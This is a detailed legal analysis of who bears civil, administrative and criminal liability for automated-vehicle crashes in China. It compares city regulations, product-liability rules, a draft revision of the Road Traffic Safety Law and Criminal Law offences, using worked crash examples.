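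These regulations are partly industrial policy, and most of their titles include words such as "development" and "promotion". The activity they support has grown fast. By the end of 2024 Chinese cities had opened about 9,800 kilometres of road to vehicles with nobody on board and issued more than 710 permits for them, according to the Shenzhen transport bureau's explanatory note (*编制说明*) to its proposed new test rules.

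The table compares the clauses in Shenzhen, Pudong, Beijing, Hangzhou and Shantou.

| Place and situation | Who answers for a violation | Who pays the victim after the insurers | Who may be sued afterwards | Private cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, driver present | Driver | Driver | Manufacturer or seller, if there was a defect | Yes, once registered |
| Shenzhen, fully automated, no driver | Owner and manager | Owner and manager | Manufacturer or seller, if there was a defect | Yes, once registered |
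| Pudong, nobody on board | Owner or manager | Enterprise to which the vehicle belongs | System developer, manufacturer, equipment supplier or another responsible party | No |
| Beijing | Left to national rules | Left to national rules | Left to national rules | Yes |
| Hangzhou | Driver or safety operator, otherwise owner or manager | No one named | No specific clause | No |
| Shantou (draft) | Driver, otherwise owner and manager | Left to national rules | No specific clause | No |

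The last column matters more now than it did in 2022 because the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved the first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025, for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing (Legal Daily, *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, 2026). Pudong's solution relies on a company being responsible for every vehicle, so it would not help someone hit by a privately owned one.

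### One crash in Shenzhen and Beijing

In October 2026, judges at the Beijing Financial Court discussed a hypothetical Level 3 crash with China National Radio (*智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔？*, 2026). In the hypothetical, Liu buys a Level 3 car and lends it to Zhou. The system prompts Zhou to take over, but Zhou does not do so in time, and the car hits and seriously injures a pedestrian while the system is still active.

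Suppose instead that the system issued no takeover request. The pedestrian was blameless and has losses of 2.6 million yuan, enough to exhaust both the death and disability limit and the medical limit of the compulsory insurance. The car is fully registered and has 2 million yuan of commercial liability cover. In either city, the compulsory insurer pays 198,000 yuan and the commercial insurer pays 2 million, leaving 402,000 yuan uninsured.

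In Shenzhen, Zhou owes the 402,000 yuan under Article 53, which applies because there was a driver in the car and the vehicle's side was responsible. Zhou can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or seller, but only by showing that the car had a defect. Article 53 does not make Liu liable.

Beijing's regulation does not settle who is responsible, so a court there would turn to national law. Judge Lin Wenbiao proposed looking at who was performing the driving task and who had control. If the system was active and had not requested a takeover, the carmaker would bear product liability. If the system had requested a takeover and the driver had not responded within a reasonable time, responsibility would return to the driver. Under Lin's approach, the carmaker should bear the final cost of this crash.

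Judge Wang Sisi explained that even when a defect is possible, the insurers and the motor-vehicle party still pay first, as usual, and can pursue the carmaker afterwards. Zhou, as the car's user, may therefore have to pay the 402,000 yuan in Beijing too. But in Beijing Zhou can argue that someone who was not driving, and whom the system never asked to drive, should not count as the motor-vehicle party. Article 53 rules out that argument in Shenzhen.

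Shenzhen's rules make it clearer than Beijing's whom the pedestrian can claim from, although Zhou may not be able to pay 402,000 yuan. In both cities, the pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer over a defect without waiting for Zhou to pay.

Beijing's abandoned draft would have led to a third result, requiring Liu to pay as the car's owner because the system was active, even though Liu was not in the car. Under the judges' reading of national law, Liu owes nothing because Liu was not at fault in lending the car.

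### How far a city can change civil liability

An ordinary city can add detail to the national rules on compensation but cannot write its own. It is debatable whether a city that specifies who must pay is adding detail or making a new rule.

Beijing's draft can be defended, for a robotaxi company that owns and runs its own cars, on the ground that national law had already made the motor-vehicle party liable and the city was only identifying that party. The argument is weak for borrowed and rented cars, because a city rule that held a blameless owner liable would contradict Article 1209 of the Civil Code. Beijing avoided this problem by leaving the matter to national provisions.

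Many cities also need their provincial legislature's approval before a regulation can take effect. Hangzhou's legislature passed its regulation in December 2023, and the provincial legislature approved it in March 2024. Beijing and Shanghai have provincial rank and do not need this approval.

Shenzhen has more legislative freedom because it can vary national laws inside its special economic zone. Under the opening articles of the regulations, Beijing's legislature acted "according to" national laws and State Council regulations, while those of Shenzhen and Pudong had to follow only the "basic principles" of those laws and regulations. 42how's *How are accidents caused by autonomous vehicles categorized* (2021) noted at the drafting stage that Shenzhen was making full use of its power to vary national laws.

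Shenzhen and Shanghai changed little about compensation, though. Their clauses apply only after national law has made the vehicle's side responsible, and they determine who on that side has to pay. They do not change the standard of fault, the 10% ceiling or the order in which insurers pay, so they do not change how much the victim should receive. They would depart most clearly from the Civil Code if an investor owned a fully automated car that another company ran in Shenzhen. Under the Code, the investor would pay only if it was at fault, whereas Article 53 names the owner without mentioning fault.

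Shenzhen could probably go further, for example by making the manufacturer compensate the victim first, but how much further is uncertain. A manufacturer could object that, under a basic principle of civil law, a producer pays for defects, and that a city cannot make it pay when nobody has proved one. The city could reply that the manufacturer would only be advancing the money and could recover it from whoever was at fault. That reply is stronger if the rule includes a workable right of recourse.

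The Supreme People's Court has since directed courts nationwide to decide compensation for automated-vehicle crashes under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. It did so in its opinion of 7 September 2026 on disputes involving AI, as National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) reported. Such an opinion cannot repeal a special economic zone regulation, so a Shenzhen court can still apply Article 53. Courts in cities without special legislative powers have little reason to apply rules outside the two statutes.

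### What a national law would displace

The draft revision would conflict with the rules in Shenzhen, Pudong and Hangzhou on who is responsible for traffic violations. Under its Article 97, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for violations that occur while the automated function is active, whereas all three cities hold a different party responsible. National Business Daily's *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理”* (2026) pointed out that national law had never before said who is responsible for these violations.

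When a new national law contradicts an ordinary local regulation, the local provision loses its force and the city must amend or repeal it. Hangzhou could therefore no longer penalise a safety operator or owner for what an active automated-driving system did. Beijing would not have to change anything, because Article 31 already refers to national rules and the new ones would apply through it.

Shenzhen and Shanghai could try to keep their clauses as permitted variations, but they would have little reason to. If a car ran a red light, the manufacturer would then be responsible in Guangzhou, but the owner or driver would be responsible in nearby Shenzhen. The Standing Committee could also treat manufacturer responsibility as a basic principle of the new law, which no zone may vary.

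The local compensation clauses would have a better chance of staying in force, because Article 91 of the draft still does not specify who the motor-vehicle party is. In a single robotaxi crash in Pudong, the manufacturer could then be responsible for the violation and the operating enterprise for the victim's losses.

### The case for and against local experiment

*Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2024) argues that national legislation was premature and that local pilots could build up experience for it. A city can correct a mistake more easily than the national legislature can, and a bad city rule harms fewer people than a bad national one. Beijing's regulation requires an annual public report on how its measures are working, which officials can use to revise the permitted roads and policies. Hangzhou protects officials from a poor appraisal for honest mistakes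 if they meet conditions such as acting diligently and limiting the damage.

Cities learn from one another. Shenzhen was the first to adopt a full regulation, but when its transport bureau proposed new test rules, it acknowledged borrowing from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Several cities also take account of tests a company has completed elsewhere, so not every company has to start again in each new city.

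These arguments are strongest for decisions about roads, test mileage and permits, and weaker for liability. Pedestrians do not choose which city's experiment they take part in, and a car can cross into a different liability regime mid-trip. A carmaker selling a Level 3 model across the country cannot give buyers one simple answer about who pays when the system makes a mistake.

The people who bear the losses may have less influence over local policy than automated-driving companies. Article 16 of Beijing's regulation requires officials to listen fully to these companies and to professional bodies when they make policy. It does not mention crash victims, car owners or insurers. A city competing for investment might be tempted to shield manufacturers from paying compensation, although Shenzhen and Pudong at least preserved recourse against them.

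A national liability rule would be better than separate city rules, even if it were imperfect. The city rules show that legislators can specify who pays without rewriting the rest of the compensation scheme, and Pudong's clause would be a reasonable model for company-owned fleets. Assigning liability for private Level 3 cars is harder. Shenzhen makes the driver liable, Beijing's draft would have made the owner liable, and local practice offers little evidence of which works better. Shenzhen's clause excludes test vehicles, and Level 3 cars have only recently reached the road, so courts have had few chances to apply it.

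## Claims against manufacturers for defective driving systems

Product liability is the main way to hold the company that made the driving system financially responsible for a crash. The injured person can sue the manufacturer directly, or an owner, operating company or insurer can pay the victim and then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer. Either way, the claimant has to show that the vehicle was defective, which is much harder to prove than the collision itself.

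### The rules in force

Six articles of the Civil Code govern these claims:

- The producer is liable for damage that a defect in its product causes (Article 1202).
- The injured person can claim from the producer or the seller. If the one who pays was not responsible for the defect, it can recover the money from the other (Article 1203).
- If the fault of a third party, such as a transport company, caused the defect, the producer or seller can recover from that party after paying (Article 1204).
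- Anyone whose safety a defect threatens can demand that the producer or seller remove the danger, even before a crash (Article 1205).
- Producers and sellers that discover a defect after sale must respond promptly, for example with a warning or recall. If they do too little or act too late, they are liable for the additional damage (Article 1206).
- A court can award punitive damages for death or serious harm to health if the producer or seller knew about the defect and sold the product anyway, or failed to take effective action under Article 1206 (Article 1207).

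The producer is strictly liable, so it must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The victim can also sue the seller without proving fault. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose China chapter comes from the law firm King & Wood, explains that the seller ultimately bears the loss only if it was at fault.

The Product Quality Law, last amended in 2018, defines a defect and lists the manufacturer's defences. In October 2023, the market regulator published a draft revision that would replace the two-part definition with a single test of unreasonable danger, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2025). The revision is not in the Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, even among the projects for preliminary research, so the current definition will probably remain in force for some time.

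Article 93 of the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would add little. In Newly Possible's translation, manufacturers and sellers are liable "in accordance with the law" if defective vehicles or parts cause a crash or make its damage worse. Liability for worsened damage would cover an airbag that failed to open, even if the driving system had made no mistake. The article does not define a defect, change the burden of proof or mention software suppliers.

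### Direct claims and recourse

A direct claim against the manufacturer is most valuable when the motor-vehicle party owes very little. For example, if a robotaxi hits another driver and the robotaxi's side was not at fault, the driver receives only 19,800 yuan from the compulsory insurance. Product liability does not depend on fault, so if the driver has losses of 1 million yuan and can prove that a defect caused the crash, the manufacturer owes the remaining 980,200 yuan.

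The 10% ceiling in crashes with pedestrians does not limit the manufacturer's liability either, because it applies only to what the motor-vehicle party owes. A careless pedestrian would still recover less because of their own fault. The car's liability insurance may not cover the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, so a product claim may be that person's only substantial claim.

A blameless pedestrian usually has less reason to sue the manufacturer, since the motor-vehicle party already owes the full loss. A claim against the manufacturer becomes important if insurance does not cover the full loss and the owner cannot pay the rest.

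Yicai's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) quotes a commentary by Supreme People's Court officials on the court's September 2026 opinion on AI disputes. According to the commentary, judges should first use the ordinary traffic rules to divide responsibility between the parties to the crash. They should then use product liability or general tort law to decide who within each side bears the final cost.

The Civil Code gives an owner who has paid a victim no express right of recourse against the manufacturer. Article 1203 mentions only producers and sellers. The recourse clauses in Shenzhen and Pudong are therefore more useful than they first appear. *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (Zhang, Zhu and Xu) describes Shenzhen's clause as a practical way to apply the Product Quality Law, and notes that such local rules leave the basis of the manufacturer's liability unchanged. Owners elsewhere can rely on the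 court's commentary but have no recourse clause.

An operating company's payment to a victim does not prove that the car was defective. If the company settles quickly with an injured cyclist, it may be unable to show a year later what went wrong with the car. If it wrote its own driving software, it has nobody else to pursue for a programming error.

### What makes a driving system defective

Under Article 46 of the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it fails to meet a national or industry standard that protects people or property. Where no such standard applies, it is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger. Chambers reports that courts also ask whether a product that meets the standard is as safe as a reasonable person would expect, so compliance does not guarantee a defence.

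Claimants have so far had few standards to rely on. A mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Business Daily. Once a standard applies to a car, a claimant who can show that the car breaches it does not need to argue about whether its danger is unreasonable.

The Supreme People's Court's opinion gives judges further factors to consider in cases involving AI products. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, lists them in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026): the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn on its own, and how much control the user has. User control should make a large difference. For example, drifting slightly out of lane might be tolerable in a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to correct it, but not in a robotaxi with no driver.

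Two cases in the People's Court Case Database, which judges consult for guidance, concern automatic emergency braking. In one, from Huaihua, Hunan province, a consumer bought an electric car after reading the seller's claims about this function and later found that it had substantial limitations. According to the manual, the system only assisted the driver, but the district court held that the car did not meet a consumer's reasonable expectations of safety and was defective.

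The intermediate court in Taizhou, Jiangsu province, reached the opposite result. It found that the braking system could not detect certain targets in some situations, but the manual had clearly warned users of this. The court held that a technical limit the user knew about was not an unreasonable danger.

The two cases ended differently even though both manuals contained a warning. The Huaihua seller had promised more than the system could do, and its disclaimer was general, whereas the Taizhou manual described the actual risk. A warning deep in a manual does not necessarily protect a carmaker whose advertising overstates what the system can do. The Supreme People's Court has since confirmed that consumers can bring civil claims over misleading statements about a vehicle's level of automation.

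The Taizhou reasoning works badly for people outside the car. A pedestrian has not read the manual and did not agree to share the road with a car that cannot detect certain objects. The Product Quality Law protects other people as well as buyers, so a court should ask what safety the public can reasonably expect. A warning might still matter if it would have led the driver to brake, but a robotaxi has no driver to warn.

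Neither judgment concerned automated driving, since emergency braking is only a Level 0 function. Chambers' June 2026 survey of significant judgments includes none on a fully driverless vehicle. One explanation is that few such vehicles have been in use. The law professor Zhang Li told Yicai that hardly any automated cars were on the road outside tests and demonstrations. How a court would judge a defect in a robotaxi can therefore only be inferred from the braking cases and the Supreme People's Court's opinion.

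### Proving the defect

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. Courts apply these requirements fairly leniently because consumers know little about the technology. If the claimant produces initial evidence of a possible defect, the court tends to make the manufacturer or seller prove that the product was safe. It may also presume causation when the defect very probably caused the injury.

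A video of a robotaxi driving into a clearly visible pedestrian without slowing down might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Shifting it would be harder after a three-vehicle crash in heavy rain. The manufacturer can also argue that something else caused the crash, such as a sensor the owner had damaged, poor maintenance, or a driver who overrode the brakes by pressing the accelerator.

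The outcome of a product case often depends on expert inspection. The parties can agree on a qualified institution or the court can appoint one, and each side can bring its own expert to challenge the findings. Inspecting a driving system may require the exact software version and the sensor recordings from the crash. Without this evidence, an inspector can examine the brakes but may be unable to tell why the software did not apply them.

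The manufacturer often holds the evidence a claimant needs, and Chinese civil procedure has no general stage at which the parties must exchange documents. A claimant can ask the court to obtain specific evidence. If a party appears to have evidence but refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. The Supreme People's Court's opinion also allows courts to order vehicle makers, sellers and operators to provide event records.

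Cost is another obstacle. Before the hearing, the claimant must normally pay a court fee proportional to the amount claimed. Victims of product accidents can ask to defer this fee, and lawyers may work for a share of the compensation. For a minor injury, a technical inspection could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

### Whether driving software is a product

The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. A car clearly qualifies, and its built-in software is part of the car. According to Sun, the Supreme People's Court's opinion supports this view by placing automated cars and other AI products with a physical form under product liability.

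The Hangzhou Internet Court, however, held in a case published in December 2025 that a generative AI tool was not a product. A user had sued the provider after the tool gave wrong information about applying to a college. The court reached this conclusion partly because the tool had no specific purpose and nobody could practically test it against a quality standard. It also considered the tool's content difficult for the provider to control and normally not very dangerous.

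Driving software differs on almost every point. It has one purpose, regulators are writing standards for it, and its errors can kill people. The same reasoning would favour treating it as a product even if a supplier sold it separately from the car. But the law does not say that it is a product, and a supplier that provides route guidance or remote assistance from a data centre could argue that it sells a service. If that argument succeeded, the claimant would have to prove fault.

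### A safe system that crashes

Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people over a given distance and an automated system injures 20 over the same distance. Three of those 20 injuries occurred when the system failed to recognise a person stepping out from behind a parked lorry. Competing systems can recognise people in that situation. The manufacturer argues that its system cannot pose an unreasonable danger because it prevents 80 injuries.

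The three victims have the better argument, because Article 46 concerns the danger in the product, and a generally good system can still contain a specific, avoidable flaw. A car with excellent brakes is still defective if its steering wheel comes off. If a single car left the factory with a badly fitted sensor, the safety record of the other cars is even less relevant.

The manufacturer's figures matter more if the flaw is difficult to fix. Making the car brake for every faint shape behind a lorry might prevent the three injuries but cause ten rear-end collisions. A court would then have to consider whether a design that was safer overall was available. In the other 17 crashes, the injury alone does not show that the system was defective, since some crashes are unavoidable for any driver.

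Chinese courts have not settled how to weigh these arguments for automated cars. Either side can rely on the test of reasonable expectations, and a court may hold a manufacturer to its advertising if it claims that its system is safer than any human.

### Undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that it had not put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that scientific and technical knowledge at that time could not have revealed the defect.

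The defence about scientific knowledge should depend on what the field as a whole was able to discover, because otherwise companies that tested less would be better protected. The defence looks promising for driving software because no company can test every situation on the road, but a defect that appears only in rare situations can still be discoverable. If a simulation could have shown that the system confuses an overturned lorry with a bridge, the defect was discoverable, even if the manufacturer never ran that simulation.

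This defence also protects the manufacturer only until it learns of the problem. After the first crash into an overturned lorry, the manufacturer must act under Article 1206. If it leaves the cars on the road without a warning or a fix, it is liable for the further damage and may face punitive damages if someone dies.

The rule about circulation could matter for robotaxis. A company that builds prototypes and runs them itself has arguably not put them into circulation or made them for sale. It would still be liable as the motor-vehicle party. But a motorist hit by such a car who could not show that anyone was at fault might also lose the product claim. A court could avoid this result by treating paid public service as circulation.

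### Defects that arrive in an update

Suppose a carmaker sells a car in 2026 with software that reliably recognises cyclists. An update in 2027 makes the software worse at recognising them, and the car hits a cyclist. The law, read literally, gives the carmaker a defence because the defect did not exist when the car went into circulation.

A court could reject this defence by treating each update as a new release of the product. That would fit the defence's purpose, since Chambers describes it as covering defects that the victim or a third party caused later, whereas the manufacturer itself causes a defect introduced by its update. The cyclist could also rely on Article 1206 if the manufacturer learned of the problem and failed to respond, or sue for ordinary negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly addresses updates, and a similar provision in the Product Quality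 Law would remove most of the doubt.

Liability is harder to decide when a newer version of the software is much better. Software released in 2026 does not become defective just because the 2028 version avoids more crashes. But if the new version fixes a known danger, the manufacturer has a duty to act, and offering the fix only to buyers of new cars would probably not be enough. An owner who repeatedly declines a safety update might share responsibility, especially if the car gave a clear warning.

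### The carmaker and its suppliers

The company that made the finished car is its producer and is liable for the whole car, including parts it bought, so the injured person does not have to work out which supplier wrote the faulty code. The carmaker can then try to recover from the supplier, usually under their contract. Under Article 1204, it can also recover from a third party whose fault caused the defect, but it would have to prove that fault.

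Tracing a driving error to one company is often difficult because many errors come from the way parts work together. A camera may meet its maker's specification, while the driving software needs a sharper image. The software company may have relied on the carmaker's data, and the carmaker may have approved the combination. Unless the contracts provide otherwise, the carmaker is likely to bear the loss.

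Identifying the liable manufacturer is harder when a software company buys ordinary cars and turns them into robotaxis by adding its own sensors and driving system. The original carmaker can argue that the defect did not exist when the car left its factory. The software company has arguably become the producer of the converted vehicle.

### When the driver is also at fault

If a Level 2 car has a defect that its driver should have noticed and corrected, the Supreme People's Court's opinion allows the victim to claim from the driver and the manufacturer or seller together, under Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each pays according to its share of responsibility. The Tsinghua University law scholar Shen Weixing explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that they pay equally if the court cannot determine each share.

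The rule can benefit drivers too. Suppose a Level 2 car injures the blameless pedestrian from the Shenzhen example, with the same losses of 2.6 million yuan and the same insurance. If the driver alone is liable, the driver again personally owes 402,000 yuan. If the court instead assigns the manufacturer 40% of the 2,402,000 yuan left after the compulsory insurance, the manufacturer owes 960,800 yuan. The driver's share is then 1,441,200 yuan, which the commercial insurance covers in full.

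If the manufacturer is bankrupt, a strict division of liability would leave the pedestrian 960,800 yuan short. The pedestrian could argue, however, that Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law still requires the motor-vehicle party to compensate a blameless victim in full.

Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that sharing liability compensates victims without overwhelming the industry. He also thinks automated driving needs its own, more detailed rules. The opinion does not extend the sharing rule to automated driving. Zhang Li told Yicai that this is mainly because there is no longer a driver, but that someone in the car might still be responsible for supervising it.

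### Proposals for reform

The most modest proposal is to change the burden of proof. Ji Xuehong, who directs an automotive research centre at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that the party with more information should bear more of the burden, because drivers rarely have a car's complete operating data. Article 97 of the draft revision would do something similar for traffic violations. A manufacturer that claims a violation was unrelated to the automated function would have to prove it.

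If manufacturers bore the burden of proof, they would only need to explain the crash in question. Ji points out that a carmaker could use its data to show that a driver ignored a takeover request or used the system outside its design operating conditions. This addresses the objection that manufacturers would end up paying for every unexplained crash because nobody can prove that complex software is free of defects. Courts already shift the burden in many product cases, and a written rule would let victims know in advance when courts will do so.

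A more ambitious reform would treat the manufacturer as the driver whenever the automated function is active. The manufacturer would then pay for any injury the driving caused, without anyone having to prove a defect. This makes particular sense for private Level 3 cars, whose owners have no influence over how the software drives. It would also make the company that the draft holds responsible for traffic violations bear civil liability.

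The objection is that the manufacturer would pay for other people's mistakes, such as an operating company's failure to clean its sensors, and might delay a technology that reduces injuries overall. Shen said fear of obstructing innovation was the most disputed issue when the court drafted its opinion. Letting the manufacturer recover the money from a careless operator would answer the first concern. The second is harder to dismiss, but manufacturers can insure the risk and include the cost in the price of the car. If the system is safer than human drivers, that cost should be lower than what motorists now pay to insure their own driving.

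Companies with a stake in this debate fund some of the research. Yu and colleagues, for example, disclose support from Baidu for work on automated-driving liability and from Huawei for a study on selling Level 3 cars to consumers. This is a reason to look for work with other funding as well, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

A third possibility is a compensation fund, which manufacturers could finance through a levy on each car or each kilometre driven. The fund would pay victims without waiting for anyone to find the cause of the crash. The government could build on the existing road accident assistance fund.

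A flat levy would charge careful and careless manufacturers the same amount and weaken their reason to improve. The levy could instead vary with each system's crash record, and the fund could recover its payments from the manufacturer when it found a defect. The fund would still add little for most pedestrians, who can already claim from the insurers and the motor-vehicle party. It would help most when a robotaxi that is not at fault hits another car, or when the losses from a serious injury exceed the insurance and the owner cannot pay the rest.

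## Traffic fines and criminal charges

A crash can lead to a penalty from the traffic police or a criminal conviction, as well as compensation. The draft revision would hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations by their automated-driving systems. It would not change the Criminal Law, under which most of the relevant offences apply only to individuals.

### Article 97 of the draft

Under the Road Traffic Safety Law now in force, the police punish the driver for a violation. If a roadside camera records the violation and the police cannot identify the driver, they can penalise the vehicle's owner or manager. Several cities have their own rules for vehicles with nobody at the wheel.

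Article 97 of the draft would require the manufacturer or importer to deal with the police over a traffic violation if the automated function was active at the time. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026) describes these companies as "responsible for handling" the violation. The Chinese phrase, *jieshou chuli*, is closer to "accept handling", which means reporting to the police and taking whatever penalty applies. Article 120 uses the same phrase for the owner of an ordinary car, who has 30 days to respond to a camera notice. Article 97 sets no penalty and does not decide who compensates a victim.

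A manufacturer that believes the violation had nothing to do with the automated function would have to prove it. It might succeed if a passenger had grabbed the steering wheel. It would struggle to blame a confusing junction, because handling junctions is part of the driving task. The draft does not specify who is responsible for the violation if the manufacturer succeeds, but the police would presumably go back to the driver, owner or manager.

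This burden of proof applies only if the function was active, and a camera photograph is unlikely to show that. Under Article 120, the police would first notify the registered owner of a private Level 3 car, who may have no record of when the function was active. Article 100 requires manufacturers to give the police data for investigating violations, so the police could check. But the draft has no rule for missing data. A reasonable rule would presume that the function was active if the owner says so and the manufacturer cannot produce its records.

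The manufacturer might also argue that it was not at fault. Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law exempts a party that proves this from punishment, unless another law or a State Council regulation provides otherwise. A company whose software had passed every required test could try this defence after an unforeseen error. Article 97 does not clearly rule it out, because its burden of proof covers whether the function was connected to the violation, not whether the company was careless. If legislators want manufacturers to answer for every violation by an active system, they should add a sentence saying so.

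### A red light after a takeover request

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a traffic light that has just turned red. The system cannot handle the roadworks beyond the junction, so it signals the commuter to take over. The car is four seconds from the stop line and is not braking.

If the commuter does nothing and the function is still active when the car crosses the line, the manufacturer is responsible for the violation, even though it could point out that the commuter ignored the request. The system was still driving and had about 55 metres to stop, so the violation was clearly related to the automated function.

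The result changes if the commuter takes control one second before the line. The function is then off, Article 95 treats the car as an ordinary one, and the commuter is responsible. But the car is only 14 metres from the line at that point, roughly the distance it needs to stop on a dry road if the commuter brakes fully at once, so almost anyone would cross it. Article 120 lets drivers ask the police to cancel a violation caught on camera for a legitimate reason, such as avoiding an emergency. A late handover might qualify, but the draft does not list it.

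The system might also switch itself off after three seconds without a response. Nobody would then be driving, but on a literal reading the commuter would still be responsible. The law professor Zheng Fei told Sixth Tone that carmakers can deactivate their systems and could tamper with them after an accident to avoid liability.

A fairer rule would treat the automated driving function as active until a person had taken control and had reasonable time to respond. The manufacturer would be responsible for any violation its system had already made unavoidable. The Ministry of Public Security could include this rule in the procedures it is to draw up under Article 103. A commuter who slept through many warnings would have a weaker case, although the manufacturer could still have designed the car to stop at a red light.

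### Fines, points and detention

Article 130 of the draft, in Newly Possible's translation, sets the ordinary fine at 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases. It lists drivers, owners and managers of motor vehicles but not manufacturers or importers, so it is unclear what fine the police could impose on manufacturers and importers under Article 97. One reading is that the manufacturer takes the driver's place and pays the driver's fine. A manufacturer could object that a penalty needs a clearer legal basis.

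Even if the fine applies, it is small for a company. If a carmaker had 100,000 cars on the road and each ran one red light a year, it would pay 20 million yuan a year in 200-yuan fines, which might be less than the cost of fixing the software. A single programming error could also cause all 100,000 violations, which separate small fines do not take into account.

For human drivers, licence points are often a stronger deterrent than the fine. Running a red light currently adds six points to a driver's record, and a driver who reaches 12 within a year has to attend training and pass a test. A company has no driving licence to lose, and it could not sensibly assign the points to an employee, who did not drive the car either. Article 146 of the draft also penalises people who accept points on behalf of the actual driver. Administrative detention is similarly hard to apply, because the police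 can detain a drunk driver for ten days but cannot detain a company, and a manager who was not driving did not commit the offence.

Chapter 8 of the draft, on legal liability, does contain penalties that could apply to manufacturers, but for other conduct:

- **Unapproved models (Article 151).** A company that makes or sells a model without approval loses the vehicles and its illegal income. It may also have to pay a fine of one to three times the vehicles' value.
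- **Substandard vehicles (Article 151).** If an approved model leaves the factory below national safety standards because of poor quality control, the regulator punishes the manufacturer under other laws.
- **Unauthorised changes (Article 157).** Anyone who adds an automated-driving system to a registered vehicle, or changes its automated function, without authorisation pays two to ten times any illegal income. If that income is below 10,000 yuan, the fine is 20,000 to 50,000 yuan. This could arguably cover a manufacturer that sends out an unapproved software update.

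Article 157 also punishes agencies that falsify results of the traffic-rule tests automated vehicles must pass. The agency pays a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, and the individuals responsible pay 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. Regulators can also suspend the affected software versions.

Chapter 6 requires manufacturers to ensure that their systems cannot start outside their design operating conditions and to cooperate with crash investigations, but Chapter 8 sets no specific penalty for violating either duty. Other laws may fill some of these gaps.

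The most serious measure is Article 101, which allows regulators to suspend or ban a driving system that poses a safety risk. This is the nearest equivalent to taking away a driver's licence, and it would hurt a robotaxi company far more than a 200-yuan fine. The ministries could build on it by counting violations for each software version and requiring a new test once the total passes a threshold. They could not introduce large fines through ministry rules, which can create only minor penalties.

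### Reactions to Article 97

Members of the Standing Committee discussed the draft in groups on 28 August. According to China News Service's *中国拟为自动驾驶划出“法治跑道”* (2026), Xu Hui said the draft would help to move road safety from a driver-centred model to one in which people, vehicles and systems work together. Wang Tiemin suggested dividing responsibility by level of automation. This would address a weakness in Article 97, which applies the same rule to a Level 3 car, whose user may have to take over, and a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

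The law professor Zheng Zhifeng told China Youth Daily that Article 97 suits the technology and should ease buyers' worries about using these cars. Carmakers appear to have said little about it in public. China News Service cites commentary that they would have to monitor their cars in real time and remain responsible for safety throughout the cars' lives. Article 97 has no time limit, so a manufacturer could still be responsible for a 15-year-old car. The draft does not specify who would be responsible if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

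The news agency also says some carmakers blamed users of driver assistance for not taking over before a crash, and Article 97 would not help those users.

### The criminal offences

Chinese courts accepted more than 43,000 criminal cases of causing a traffic accident and more than 230,000 of dangerous driving in 2025, according to People's Daily's *辅助驾驶，车主不能免责！* (2026). Almost all the law on these offences comes from conventional driving. The table lists the main offences that could apply to a crash involving an automated vehicle.

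| Offence in the Criminal Law | What it requires | Who could commit it | Can the company be convicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a traffic accident (Article 133) | A breach of traffic rules that causes death, serious injury or heavy property loss | A driver, including a safety operator who has taken over or a remote operator who is steering; a manager who orders illegal driving | No |
| Dangerous driving (Article 133-1) | Mainly drunk driving or racing, even without a crash | A driver, including the user of an assistance system | No |
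| Causing a major accident at work (Article 134) | A breach of work safety rules that causes death, serious injury or heavy loss | A safety operator, remote operator, engineer or manager | No |
| Making or selling products that fail safety standards (Article 146) | A product below a national or industry safety standard that causes serious harm | The managers and staff responsible | Yes |

### Causing a traffic accident

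The basic sentence for this offence is up to three years in prison. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation from 2000, one death is normally enough for a conviction if the defendant bears full or main responsibility for the crash.

A criminal court cannot simply adopt the police's determination of who was responsible for an accident. In guiding case No. 269, which the Supreme People's Court published in February 2026, the defendant was acquitted. According to People's Daily, if the police held someone mainly or fully responsible because they fled, the court must still examine what caused the crash. Fleeing does not count if it neither caused the crash nor made the harm worse. Similarly, a police finding that a robotaxi was fully responsible would not show that any particular person had committed a crime.

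The main difficulty in applying the offence of causing a traffic accident to automated driving is that the offence concerns driving. Pi Yong, a law professor at Tongji University, argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* (2022) that a manufacturer or engineer cannot commit it because they make the car and do not drive it. A passenger cannot commit it either, having no control over the vehicle. An owner who fails to check an automated car before a trip is also not driving. If that failure counted as driving, Pi points out, a careless bus mechanic would also be guilty of the offence.

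Some scholars disagree and would extend the offence to manufacturers and software suppliers. This would require a change in the law, because Article 30 of the Criminal Law makes companies criminally liable only for offences that the law expressly applies to them.

Whether a remote operator is driving depends on the task. An employee who steers a robotaxi around an obstacle from a control room is driving it in any ordinary sense, but one who only confirms that the car may pass a parked lorry probably is not, since the system still steers and brakes. A manager can be guilty without touching the controls, because the 2000 interpretation covers managers and vehicle owners who order someone to drive illegally. It does not fit a manager who sends out an empty robotaxi, because there is no driver to order.

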